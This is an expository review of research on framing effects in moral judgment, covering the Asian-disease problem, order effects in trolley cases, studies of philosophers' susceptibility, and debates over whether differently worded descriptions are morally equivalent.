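# Framing effects in moral judgment when there is no agreed right answer

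## What framing effects are and when a moral answer has no agreed standard

A framing effect is a systematic difference in how people judge the same case when only its presentation changes. The difference may come from the wording, the order in which people read several cases, or the point of view from which a case is told. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) named the effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, and a problem about a disease in that paper is still the standard example.

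### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs to combat it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group of 155 read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first program.

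Both wordings describe the same two programs. Under the sure program, 200 of 600 people survive, which means 400 die. Under the gamble, a one-third chance of saving everyone is a one-third chance that nobody dies. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that, unless the programs differ in some morally relevant way, anyone who favors the sure program in one version should favor it in the other. Both programs also save 200 people on average, since the gamble's expected number of survivors is (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200, as Voorhoeve (2009) calculates in the introduction to an interview with Kahneman, *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* The programs differ in risk, and the majority's attitude to that risk reversed with the wording.

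Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by people's different starting points. Readers of the "saved" version tend to start from a world in which all 600 die and count survivors as gains. Readers of the "die" version start from a world in which everyone lives and count deaths as losses. In prospect theory, their model of choice, each further gain adds less value than the one before it. Saving 200 people for certain is therefore worth more than a third as much as saving 600, and people choose the sure program. Each further death likewise adds less badness than the one before it, so 400 certain deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and people gamble to avoid them.

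The students were asked which program they favored, not which was morally right. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments on moral framing and found a small average effect after correcting for publication bias. They did not count a bare preference as a moral judgment, but they did count a medical decision made on someone else's behalf. The disease problem arguably belongs with such decisions, since the 600 lives are other people's.

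### Frames and invariance

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's own conception of the acts, outcomes and chances involved, which depends on habits and norms as well as on wording. Most later experiments use a narrower idea. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, a review of the concept for policy analysis, attributes this partly to convenience, because experimenters can easily change a description but not a person's habits. In the narrower sense, a frame is a way of presenting a case that is meant to leave the morally relevant facts unchanged, though some critics doubt that even the two disease descriptions give readers the same information.

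A framing effect violates invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of a case receive the same judgment. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) list invariance as one of four assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice. Many theorists had challenged another of the four, the rule that a choice should ignore any circumstance in which the options have the same outcome. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that nobody had challenged invariance, which is so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Yet people violate it in ways that Tversky and Kahneman thought "too systematic to be dismissed as random error".

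One kind of framing, valence framing, describes the same outcome by its good side or its bad side, as in the disease problem. In a medical example from the 1986 paper, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was preferred by 18% of respondents when the results were given as the number of patients alive at each stage, and by 44% when the same results were given as the number dead. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

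An order effect is a change in the judgment of a case caused by the cases shown before it. Studies usually use the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) reviews several experiments in which people rated diverting the trolley as less permissible if they had just read a version in which the rescuer pushes a bystander into its path. Training in philosophy does not seem to reduce the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) cite their earlier finding that the order of two scenarios shifted professional philosophers' answers at least as much as other people's.

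Point-of-view framing changes who acts in the story. Schwitzgebel (2013) describes an experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz in which 65% of students thought it permissible to throw the switch when the text put "you" beside it, compared with 90% when it put "John" there. The groups had only 43 and 42 members. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a much larger study of laypeople and moral philosophers, which suggests that the point-of-view effect probably does not exist. Of the five problems they tried, a disease-type problem produced the largest effect.

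### Ground truth, bias and noise

With a factual question, it is often possible to find out which frame misled people. Suppose five people estimate the length of a 100-meter field by eye and guess 86, 88, 90, 92 and 94 meters. A tape measure provides the ground truth, a right answer established independently of the guesses. The average guess is 90 meters, which is 10 meters too short. This error is bias, a systematic departure of judgments from the true value. The guesses also differ from one another by a few meters in no particular pattern, and this unsystematic scatter is noise. Averaging over more people reduces noise but not bias, so the average of a thousand more guesses from similar people would still be close to 90 meters.

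Bias and noise together make up the whole error. In the example, the mean squared error is 108, which is the sum of the squared bias (100) and the mean squared distance of the guesses from their own average (8). For this reason, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat human judgment as a form of measurement in their book *Noise*, and they observe that even scientific measurement always contains some bias and some noise.

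Suppose these five people had been asked "How short is the field?", and five others, asked how long it is, gave an average answer of 103 meters. The 13-meter difference between the two groups' averages is a framing effect. With the tape, we can tell that the "short" group's average was ten meters too low and the "long" group's was three meters too high. Without the tape, we would still know that the averages differ by 13 meters, but not how much of the error belongs to each wording.

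An excerpt from *Noise* on Maria Shriver's website illustrates the same asymmetry with shooting targets seen from behind, where only the bullet holes are visible. An observer can tell which team shoots erratically but, without seeing the bull's-eye, can't tell which team shoots off-center. Scatter can be measured even when the true answer is, in the book's words, "unknown or even unknowable".

Sometimes an agreed standard can show which frame is at fault without any measurement. In another problem from the 1981 paper, 150 people made two choices between gambles for money, and 73% picked a pair that together gave them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the pair that gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the sums for another group and offered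 the two combinations directly, all 86 respondents chose the better one. Everybody accepts that more money is better than less, so we can tell that the faulty frame is the one that split the decision in two.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote of the disease problem that "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned". They compared frames to vantage points in a mountain range. A traveler who sees the relative height of two peaks change along the road knows that some of these impressions are wrong, even without knowing which, because the peaks have true heights. They added that choices lack an objective standard of that kind.

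People disagree about whether a judgment can be called an error without such a standard. *Signal failure*, Prospect's review of *Noise*, cites the book's admission that its equation for error does not apply to evaluative judgments, because error depends on a true value. The reviewer objects that sentencing is an evaluative judgment, yet the book criticizes noise in sentencing. The objection is fair about the word "error", but weaker against the criticism itself, since two people who get very different sentences for the same crime have a grievance whether or not a true sentence exists. The reviewer agrees that the variation is unfair. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony defines noise as *unwanted* variability and gives the example of two doctors who give one patient different diagnoses. At least one of the doctors must be wrong, but it is unclear whether the same is true when two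 people reach different moral verdicts.

### Three reasons why a moral question may lack a standard

There is no agreed standard for judging which program against the disease would be right, and people who accept this may have quite different reasons for it.

One possible reason is that there is no fact to measure. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, defines moral realism as four claims: that moral language should be read literally, that moral statements express beliefs, that some moral truths exist, and that these truths do not depend on minds or language. Koon notes that emotivists, who think "wrong" expresses a feeling and describes nothing, reject all four. Error theorists reject the third. They think people who make moral claims are trying to state truths, but that no moral truths exist. If either view is correct, there is no true verdict on the two programs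 for a frame to distort. Relativists and constructivists deny only that moral truths are independent of minds. They can accept that a verdict is true or false relative to what some person or community accepts, or would accept under suitable conditions.

It may also be that one program is right but nobody can verify which. Asking an expert would help only if we could tell who the experts are. Surveyors earn their reputation from people who can check their figures with a tape. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert instead depend on moral theory, because an expert must possess and use knowledge of the correct or best one. Anyone certifying the expert would then need a good part of the knowledge the expert was supposed to provide.

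Or people may accept different standards. Someone who thinks it wrong to risk saving nobody will choose the sure program. Someone who thinks the 600 should share one fate will choose the gamble. Someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer either. Experts disagree about moral standards too. Singh points out that moral philosophers have long disagreed about general theories and about particular issues such as abortion, and treats this as a major challenge for realists. Yet none of the three standards for the disease problem depends on whether a sentence counts the survivors or the dead. A person who holds either of the first two and switches programs with the wording has therefore violated their own standard, even if no one can show that the standard is correct. A person who counts only expected deaths can switch without violating theirs, because it permits both programs.

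Moral realism is compatible with the claims that nobody can check the moral facts and that people judge by different standards. Those claims are about the people judging, whereas denying that there are moral facts is a claim about morality itself. A field has a length even if two surveyors with different tapes disagree about it. Relativists go beyond observing that standards differ and hold that there is nothing further for those standards to get right.

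Undefined correctness means that two moral answers conflict and no agreed standard settles which is right, either because there is no fact or because none can be checked. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart in practice, and both leave people without an agreed way to settle the conflict. Kahneman took a similar view in his interview with Voorhoeve. He said that people start with powerful moral intuitions that contradict one another, and build systems that suppress some and keep others. Where they end up depends on where they start and on the rhetoric they use, and there is "no unique solution". His claim is about the methods people have for resolving such conflicts, so it would be true even if there were a moral fact that all the methods missed.

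The inconsistency is also hard to attribute to any one student, because the 152 who read about lives saved and the 155 who read about deaths were different people (a between-subjects design). No student was shown to have contradicted themselves, and each could have defended their choice. A student who had answered both versions and switched would have had a conflict to resolve, and Tversky and Kahneman remarked that the theory of rational choice requires people to resolve such conflicts but gives them no guidance on how. A health ministry that surveyed the public before choosing a program would have a different problem, because the majority it found would depend on which version it had printed. When two frames produce opposite verdicts and nothing shows which is right, it is unclear what has gone wrong and for whom.

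## How far wording and order change human moral judgments

In the disease problem, a change of wording cut the share of people who chose the sure program from 72% to 22%. Later experiments have found much smaller shifts on average. Most of them compare "lives saved" wording with "lives lost" wording, or change the order in which people read several cases.

### Lives saved and lives lost

McDonald and colleagues pooled the experiments on valence framing in a meta-analysis. They found 3,613 articles in three databases and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment had to present a case about a moral topic, such as killing, unfairness or lying, in a positive and a negative version. The two versions had to have the same expected value, so that neither offered more survivors on average.

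These experiments used different questions and scales, so the team converted every result to a common measure called Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Under a standard conversion for questions with two options, a d of 0.5 is roughly equivalent to 61% of people choosing an option in one frame and 39% choosing it in the other. The original disease problem has a d of about 1.2.

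The average d was 0.50 across the between-subjects experiments and 0.67 across the within-subject experiments, which showed both frames to the same people. These figures have different denominators, so the difference between them does not establish that frames have more influence on people who see both. Suppose that ratings of an act have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a frame shifts the average rating by 1 point. Comparing two groups gives a d of 1/2, or 0.5. Now suppose that the same people rate the act in both frames, and that their individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point. The within-subject d is then 1/1, or 1.0, even though the frame shifted the average rating by the same amount.

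The average of 0.50 is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find large effects. McDonald and colleagues plotted each study's effect against its precision and found that small studies with small effects were mostly missing. Many results also fell close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, which they took as a sign that journals had been selective or that some researchers had adjusted their analyses until they crossed it. When they estimated which studies were missing and added 93 imaginary ones to fill the gap, the average fell to 0.22, equivalent to about 55% against 45% on a question with two options. This correction assumes that the missing studies were carried out but not published. If small experiments found larger effects for some other reason, such as closer control over what participants read, 0.22 is too low. The team concluded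 that the effect is between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation.

The size of the effect also varies between experiments. McDonald and colleagues' estimate of this variation implies that about 95% of the true effects lie between d = −0.1 and d = 1.1, before any correction for publication bias. Some frames may therefore have no effect, while others have twice the average effect. The team could explain little of the variation. Effects were similar for students and other people, and for people tested online and in person. Cases involving human lives produced a d of 0.51 and other cases 0.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

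### Choices and moral judgments

The size of the framing effect varied with the type of scenario. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from close variants, which changed the number of lives at stake or replaced the disease with another catastrophe. About 85% of the evidence therefore concerns essentially one case. The average d was 0.55 for the original problem and 0.46 for everything else, and the close variants produced effects about as large as the original did. If every effect size counted equally, the remaining 36 would average around 0.3. This crude calculation suggests that the disease problem produces unusually large framing effects.

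It is also debatable whether the disease problem tests moral judgment at all, since it asks people which program they favor. Demaree-Cotton (2014) left it out of her survey of the evidence, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, for this reason. She argues that choosing a course of action differs from evaluating its moral status, and that people probably process the two questions differently. Someone who chooses the sure program can still think the gamble acceptable, so if they choose the gamble in the other frame, their view of what is permissible may not have changed. Demaree-Cotton also observes that questions about choices and preferences seem to produce larger framing effects than questions about right and wrong.

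By contrast, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, count the decision as a moral judgment because other people's lives are at stake. McDonald and colleagues presumably included the problem for the same reason.

Which view to take depends on what we want to know. A health ministry that asks the public to choose a program will act on the choice, so the choice matters. But if we want to know whether people's beliefs about right and wrong are stable, Demaree-Cotton's rule is better, and the figures of 0.50 and 0.22 are mostly evidence about something else. Explicitly moral questions also vary in wording. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, had people judge 15 short stories using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", because they worried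 that such differences made studies hard to compare.

Studies of valence framing in the trolley problem have had mixed results. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that people were more willing to divert the trolley when the action was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. They asked people what they would do, so Demaree-Cotton excludes this study as well. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a later framing study of the trolley problem with 1,040 participants, found no significant difference in people's choices.

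### Order effects in trolley cases

Studies of order more often ask directly about right and wrong, and most use a few standard versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, the basic version, someone diverts a trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Loop is like Switch, except that the side track leads back to the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the person on the side track were not there to stop it. Most people accept diverting the trolley in Switch, but far fewer accept pushing the man.

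Demaree-Cotton collected the results of three experiments on these cases. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) had people judge Switch and Footbridge in either order. Liao, Wiegmann, Alexander and Vong (2012) asked people about Loop after they had read either Switch or Footbridge. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) presented five trolley cases, starting with either the most or the least acceptable. The table gives the share of people who objected to acting in each case, meaning they called the act impermissible, said it should not be done, or did not call it acceptable.

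| Case | Experiment | Objected when a milder case came first | Objected when a harsher case came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Lanteri and colleagues | 6% | 22% |
| Switch | Wiegmann and colleagues | 32% | 68% |
| Loop | Liao and colleagues | 34% | 56% |
| Footbridge | Lanteri and colleagues | 54% | 52% |
| Footbridge | Wiegmann and colleagues | 76% | 80% |

(In the rows for Switch and Footbridge, the case itself was sometimes the one that came first.)

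In Loop and in the second Switch experiment, the order of the cases changed the majority judgment. Most people judged diverting the trolley in Loop impermissible when asked after Footbridge, but permissible when asked after Switch.

The largest shift in the table is also the least certain. Wiegmann and colleagues had only 25 people in each order, so 32% and 68% were 8 and 17 people, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 10 to 60 percentage points. Demaree-Cotton adds that the question after each case asked only whether the agent should act. The instructions at the start told people to answer in terms of morality, but some may have forgotten this by the time they answered.

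Order can also affect judgments about more ordinary situations. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), a man sells a car that he knows may have a manufacturing defect and lies to the buyer about it. Participants rated how immoral this was when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Among those who started with the stranger, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend. The order affected whether participants thought friendship made the lie worse, but it need not have changed whether they thought the lie was wrong.

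That result bears on a proposed defense of moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from other beliefs. The defense is that people's sense of which features matter morally may be steadier than their verdicts on cases, which are easy to shift. Andow tested this idea, and *Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh, 2021) presents intuitions about which features matter as good news for intuitionism. But whether it is worse to deceive a friend is a question about which features matter, and the order of the stories in Haidt and Baron's experiment changed many people's answers.

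### Which cases resist

In the table, judgments about Footbridge barely change. Demaree-Cotton describes the case as immune to order effects and mentions two possible reasons. The first, from work by Wiegmann and Waldmann, is that order affects only cases whose causal structure is ambiguous. People can see turning the trolley as rescuing five or as sending a trolley toward someone, and the preceding case may make one of these views more prominent. Pushing a man off a bridge is harder to see in more than one way. The second is that order affects only actions people normally regard as permissible. Demaree-Cotton points out that this would be somewhat reassuring, since frames would then sometimes make people too strict but never lead them to approve of something wrong.

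A larger experiment casts doubt on the idea that order doesn't affect judgments of pushing. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, about 1,400 people with graduate degrees rated trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Diverting the trolley averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Pushing someone in front of the trolley averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. That is less than a third of the change for diverting, and the effect is small enough (d = 0.18) that an experiment with 25 people in each order would usually fail to detect it. People judged pushing less harshly after reading about diverting, so order can make people more tolerant as well as stricter.

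People seem to adjust their second answer to fit their first, and they adjust some judgments much more readily than others. The order therefore also affected whether people distinguished between the two cases. When the switch came first, 24% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 45% when the push came first.

Demaree-Cotton suspects that these experiments overstate how easily frames change moral judgments. Research on other subjects has found weaker framing effects, or none, when people hold strong attitudes or feel personally involved. Trolley problems are remote from most people's lives, and psychologists use them because it is hard to see what the right answer is. The philosopher Shafer-Landau has insisted that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that deliberately torturing a child is wrong, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would prove him mistaken.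 But Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that researchers have yet to confirm that everyday moral judgments resist framing. Her argument also gives little reason to expect such resistance in hard cases, which are the ones where people are most likely to seek advice or hold a vote.

### Moral philosophers

In their 2012 study of trolley problems and two other kinds of case, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that people who study such cases for a living are harder to sway than other people. One kind compared causing harm with failing to prevent it, for example snatching a life preserver from a drowning person versus declining to offer one's own. The other concerned moral luck, as when two people drive drunk and only one of them kills somebody.

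Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment gave expertise a better chance to reduce framing effects. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Most philosophers would recognize the cases, and someone who had read the first trolley case could probably guess what was coming next. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to reflect, to think of arguments on both sides, and to consider how they would respond if the case were described differently. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

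None of this reduced the effects. In a disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described deaths and 32% when it described lives saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap was slightly larger among philosophers, but chance could easily explain the difference. On the trolley cases, order may have affected philosophers a little less than other people, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The study was large enough to detect even a small advantage for philosophers, so its failure to find one is some evidence that they don't have one.

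Ethics specialists were no less affected by the order of the cases than other philosophers. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases as equivalent when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. Among other philosophers, the figure rose only from 42% to 52%. There were just 99 specialists, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into a difference that emerged from many comparisons. But philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they already had a stable opinion about them, were also no less affected than their colleagues.

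People told to reflect took about twice as long over the trolley cases, and 39% of them rated the two cases as equivalent, compared with 54% of those not told to reflect. Reflection therefore led more people to distinguish between the cases, but the order in which they read the cases affected their ratings just as much.

Philosophers may also adapt their principles to fit the judgments that a frame has produced. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed this doctrine after reading the side-effect cases first, compared with 46% of those who first read the cases of harm as a means. People without philosophical training showed no such pattern. A general tendency of this kind would seriously undermine attempts to correct intuitions with principles,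 because the frame would already have influenced the principles. But the 2015 study failed to reproduce the result, with 59% endorsement in one order and 62% in the other.

The later study did find a related effect. Half of the participants read about pushing someone into the trolley's path, and the other half read about dropping the person through a trapdoor by pulling a lever. Of the philosophers who read about the lever, 32% later said that harming someone face to face in order to help others is morally better than doing so impersonally, compared with 22% of those who read about the push. Other participants showed no clear difference. The evidence that framing influences philosophers' principles is therefore much less consistent than the evidence that it influences their verdicts.

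Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on math problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups. These skills apparently do not help much with the disease problem. Experts in other fields fare no better on it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention an experiment in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to its framing than college students.

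One likely reason is that philosophers who judge a trolley case after reading another one never learn what they would have said in the other order, let alone which answer was right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce such biases, which logic and reflection have failed to do. Their results surprised them, and they are still inclined to think that order and wording would lose most of their influence at a high enough level of expertise.

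### Changes within one person

Nearly all of these figures compare groups, so they don't show how many individuals would change their answer if the wording or order changed. In the Loop experiment, 34% of the people who saw one order objected to diverting the trolley, compared with 56% of those who saw the other. The share of people who would have answered differently in the other order could be anywhere from 22% to 90%. It would be 22% if everyone who switched did so in the same direction. Switches in opposite directions would cancel out in the group totals, so the true share could be higher, reaching 90% (34% plus 56%) if nobody would object in both orders.

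A group comparison also doesn't show how the changes are distributed across people. Demaree-Cotton points out that if frames determine 20% of answers, everyone could be susceptible one time in five, or a fifth of people could be susceptible every time and the rest immune. The second possibility would be more troubling to someone who suspects they belong to that fifth. Demaree-Cotton thinks the actual distribution is probably somewhere in between, since research outside ethics has found that some traits partly protect people against some frames.

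To find out how far moral framing effects extend, researchers have to show both frames to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, arguing that comparisons between groups cannot give an accurate estimate. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They also wrote that all earlier experiments on moral framing had compared groups. McDonald and colleagues, whose team included Sinnott-Armstrong, counted 19 articles with within-subject results, far fewer than the 86 that used separate groups.

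*Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract, reports a larger within-subject experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In 62% of pairs, people answered the two cases differently. The researchers counted any difference as an inconsistency, and some people would move by a point if they answered an identical question twice, so the 62% is not the share of moral verdicts that framing reversed. Still, answers in the inconsistent pairs differed by an average of about 1.7 points, a substantial gap on a scale whose ends are only 5 points apart.

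The participants then had a chance to answer again. One group saw the cases separately, as before, and fully resolved 38% of their inconsistencies. Another group saw both members of each pair on the same screen and resolved 52%. A third group, who also saw their earlier answers and were asked whether those answers were consistent, resolved 51%. Putting the cases side by side helped, but the researchers found no strong evidence that asking people about their consistency helped further.

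The improvement shows that within-subject experiments also have a limitation. People who see both frames may notice the resemblance and make their answers consistent, which would hide some of the framing effect. Even without noticing, they may carry their first answer over to the second case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw something like this when each participant read one problem about lives saved and another about deaths. Answers to the second problem moved toward those typical of the opposite frame, as though the first wording still had some influence. A within-subject experiment may therefore underestimate how differently the same people would have answered if they had seen only one version, as voters and patients usually do.

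In *Fallible but improvable*, at least a third of all pairs were still inconsistent after the second look. People who openly recognized an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some of them left it as it was. Others brought their answers closer together without ever saying they had been inconsistent.

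## Whether two descriptions of a case are morally equivalent

A change of verdict violates invariance only if the two descriptions are equivalent. Anyone who calls the change a mistake therefore has to show that nothing important changed besides the wording. Researchers have used "equivalent" in at least three senses.

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each follows from the other. When 600 people are at risk, "200 people will be saved" follows from "400 people will die" and vice versa, as long as both numbers are exact. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) introduced a stricter standard, information equivalence, which requires that a listener could not infer anything relevant to the choice from the speaker's wording. Two descriptions are morally equivalent if they do not differ in any way that bears on the right verdict.

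Whether different judgments of two cases are morally inconsistent depends on whether the cases are morally equivalent. Demaree-Cotton points out that "turning the trolley is wrong", said of a story about killing one person, does not logically contradict "turning the trolley is not wrong", said of a story about saving five, because the judgments are strictly about two different stories. They conflict because people who judge a case commit themselves to the same judgment of any other case that has no morally relevant difference. In her example, someone who condemns an act must also condemn it when a narrator with a Scottish accent tells the same story.

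Descriptions can be morally equivalent without being logically equivalent. A story in which John diverts the trolley has different content from one in which Peter does, but nobody thinks the name matters. Logically equivalent descriptions can also differ morally, because they can leave listeners with different beliefs about the facts.

### What listeners infer from a choice of words

People rate ground beef more favorably when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". As Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain, psychologists have usually attributed this to the pleasant associations of "lean", which would make the higher rating a mistake. But the two labels may also imply different things. "75% lean" suggests that beef is typically less lean than this, and "25% fat" suggests that it is typically less fatty. Shoppers who pick up on these suggestions form different beliefs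 about how the beef compares with other beef, depending on which label they see, so it is reasonable for them to rate it differently.

Framing effects are usually taken to show that people are choosing irrationally. Sher and McKenzie argue that they support this conclusion only if the frames are equivalent in information as well as in logic. When logically equivalent frames convey different information, they call it information leakage.

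The same argument applies to some moral cases. An official who says that a program will save 200 people seems to be comparing it with a disaster in which everyone dies. If the official says instead that 400 people will die under the program, the comparison seems to be with a world in which everyone lives, and the official may be warning against the program. A member of the public who knows nothing else about the program has some reason to let the official's wording influence their judgment of it.

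The argument is weaker when a text already gives all the facts. A narrator who writes "kill the one" instead of "save the five" may reveal disapproval of diverting the trolley, but that disapproval is evidence that diverting it is wrong only if the narrator is a good judge of right and wrong. A reader who changes their verdict because of it is deferring to a stranger's moral opinion.

Information leakage also doesn't make people's answers more accurate in an experiment. Researchers assign the wording at random, so it carries no information about the program or about anyone's opinion of it. Participants don't know this, and their inference from the wording may be sensible, but its conclusion is still unfounded. Showing that participants are rational therefore doesn't show that their verdicts are correct.

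McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) distinguish attribute framing, in which people evaluate one thing described on one dimension, from risky-choice framing, which includes the disease problem. Information leakage is easiest to see in attribute framing, where the speaker only decides which end of a scale to mention. The disease problem is more complicated because its descriptions leave something out.

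### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

In the disease problem, the "saved" version says what will happen to 200 people under the sure program but doesn't mention the other 400, and the "die" version does the reverse. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that the sure program's description is therefore incomplete, while the gamble's description covers both possible outcomes.

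The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many readers fill this gap by treating the numbers as minimums. On that reading, the sure program might save more than 200 people if the description says 200 will be saved, and fewer than 200 if it says 400 will die. Readers of the first version would then have a good reason to choose the sure program, and readers of the second to gamble. Neither group would violate invariance, because they would be judging different programs.

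Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly", and Simmons and Nelson (2013) report his results in *Exactly*. With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the sure program in the "saved" version and 26% chose it in the "die" version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 percentage points to 16. But each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant. With groups that small, a measured gap of 16 points is compatible with no real gap or with one as large as the original.

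Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even when the wording included "exactly". They also cite a colleague who uses "exactly" when he gives the problem to his students. Over two years, 63% of those who read the "saved" version chose the sure program, compared with 25% of those who read the "die" version. Mandel wrote a separate reply to the replication.

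Mandel found further evidence for his view in another of his 2014 experiments, which *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) summarizes. He looked at how participants had interpreted the numbers. Those who took them to mean "at least", the most common interpretation, showed the usual framing effect, while those who read them as exact did not. The few who took them to mean "at most" showed the opposite effect. Mandel's explanation predicts this pattern. However, he did not assign the interpretations at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and some people may have settled on whichever interpretation best justified their choice.

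Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both halves of the outcome. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual partial descriptions, people chose the gamble 24% of the time in the gain version and 48% in the loss version. Other participants read complete descriptions, equivalent to "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" or "200 people will not die and 400 people will die". They chose the gamble 25% of the time in the gain version and 35% in the loss version. Complete descriptions reduced the gap from about 24 points to 10. Earlier studies had typically found no gap with complete descriptions, but most of them were small.

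DeKay also varied which half of each outcome the text left out, with very large effects. The table shows the share of choices that went to the gamble and uses numbers from the original disease problem as an illustration.

| What the text said about the sure program | What it said about the gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people will be saved | 2/3 chance that nobody will be saved | 11% |
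| 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die | 82% |
| 400 people will not be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved | 62% |
| 200 people will not die | 2/3 chance that 600 people will die | 21% |

In the first two rows, the usual framing effect is about three times its normal size. In the last two, it reverses, and people gambled more often when the text was about saving than about dying. People evidently responded more to whether the text mentioned the good or the bad half of an outcome than to whether it used "saved" or "die".

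A large part of the classic effect therefore seems to depend on partial descriptions. These are equivalent only if readers take the numbers as exact and work out the missing half. Readers who don't may be careless, but they are not necessarily inconsistent. The 10 points that remain with complete descriptions are harder to excuse, because those descriptions leave no number to misread. DeKay's best-fitting model assumes that a phrase like "400 people will not be saved" seems less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" seems less good than "nobody will die". The first difference makes the sure program more attractive in the gain version, and the second makes it less attractive in the loss version. If this is right, people are responding to the grammar of the sentences, which has nothing to do with the merits of the programs.

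### When "you" replaces "John"

Stories that differ in who acts are not logically equivalent, so they are morally equivalent only if it makes no moral difference who acts. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, treated this difference as irrelevant. They concluded that people hold others to different moral standards than themselves in the same situation. Their participants were less willing to approve of diverting the trolley when the actor was "you" than when it was "John".

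Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found the opposite pattern among philosophers. According to Demaree-Cotton's summary, 89% of philosophers thought it permissible to divert the trolley when the text used "you", compared with 64% when it used "John". The study also used Bernard Williams's story in which a traveler named Jim can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When "you" replaced "Jim", the share of philosophers who thought shooting was obligatory rose from 9% to 36%, while the share of non-philosophers fell from 53% to 19%.

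The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that the agent's identity is morally irrelevant, so he counts these shifts as framing effects and as evidence that moral intuitions are unreliable. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, arguing that people know a great deal about their own attitudes, emotions and abilities, and almost nothing about Jim's. When the agent is "you", readers can reasonably use this knowledge to judge what the agent's motives would be, how badly the act would affect the agent afterwards, and whether the agent could carry it out. All of these might affect whether the act is right.

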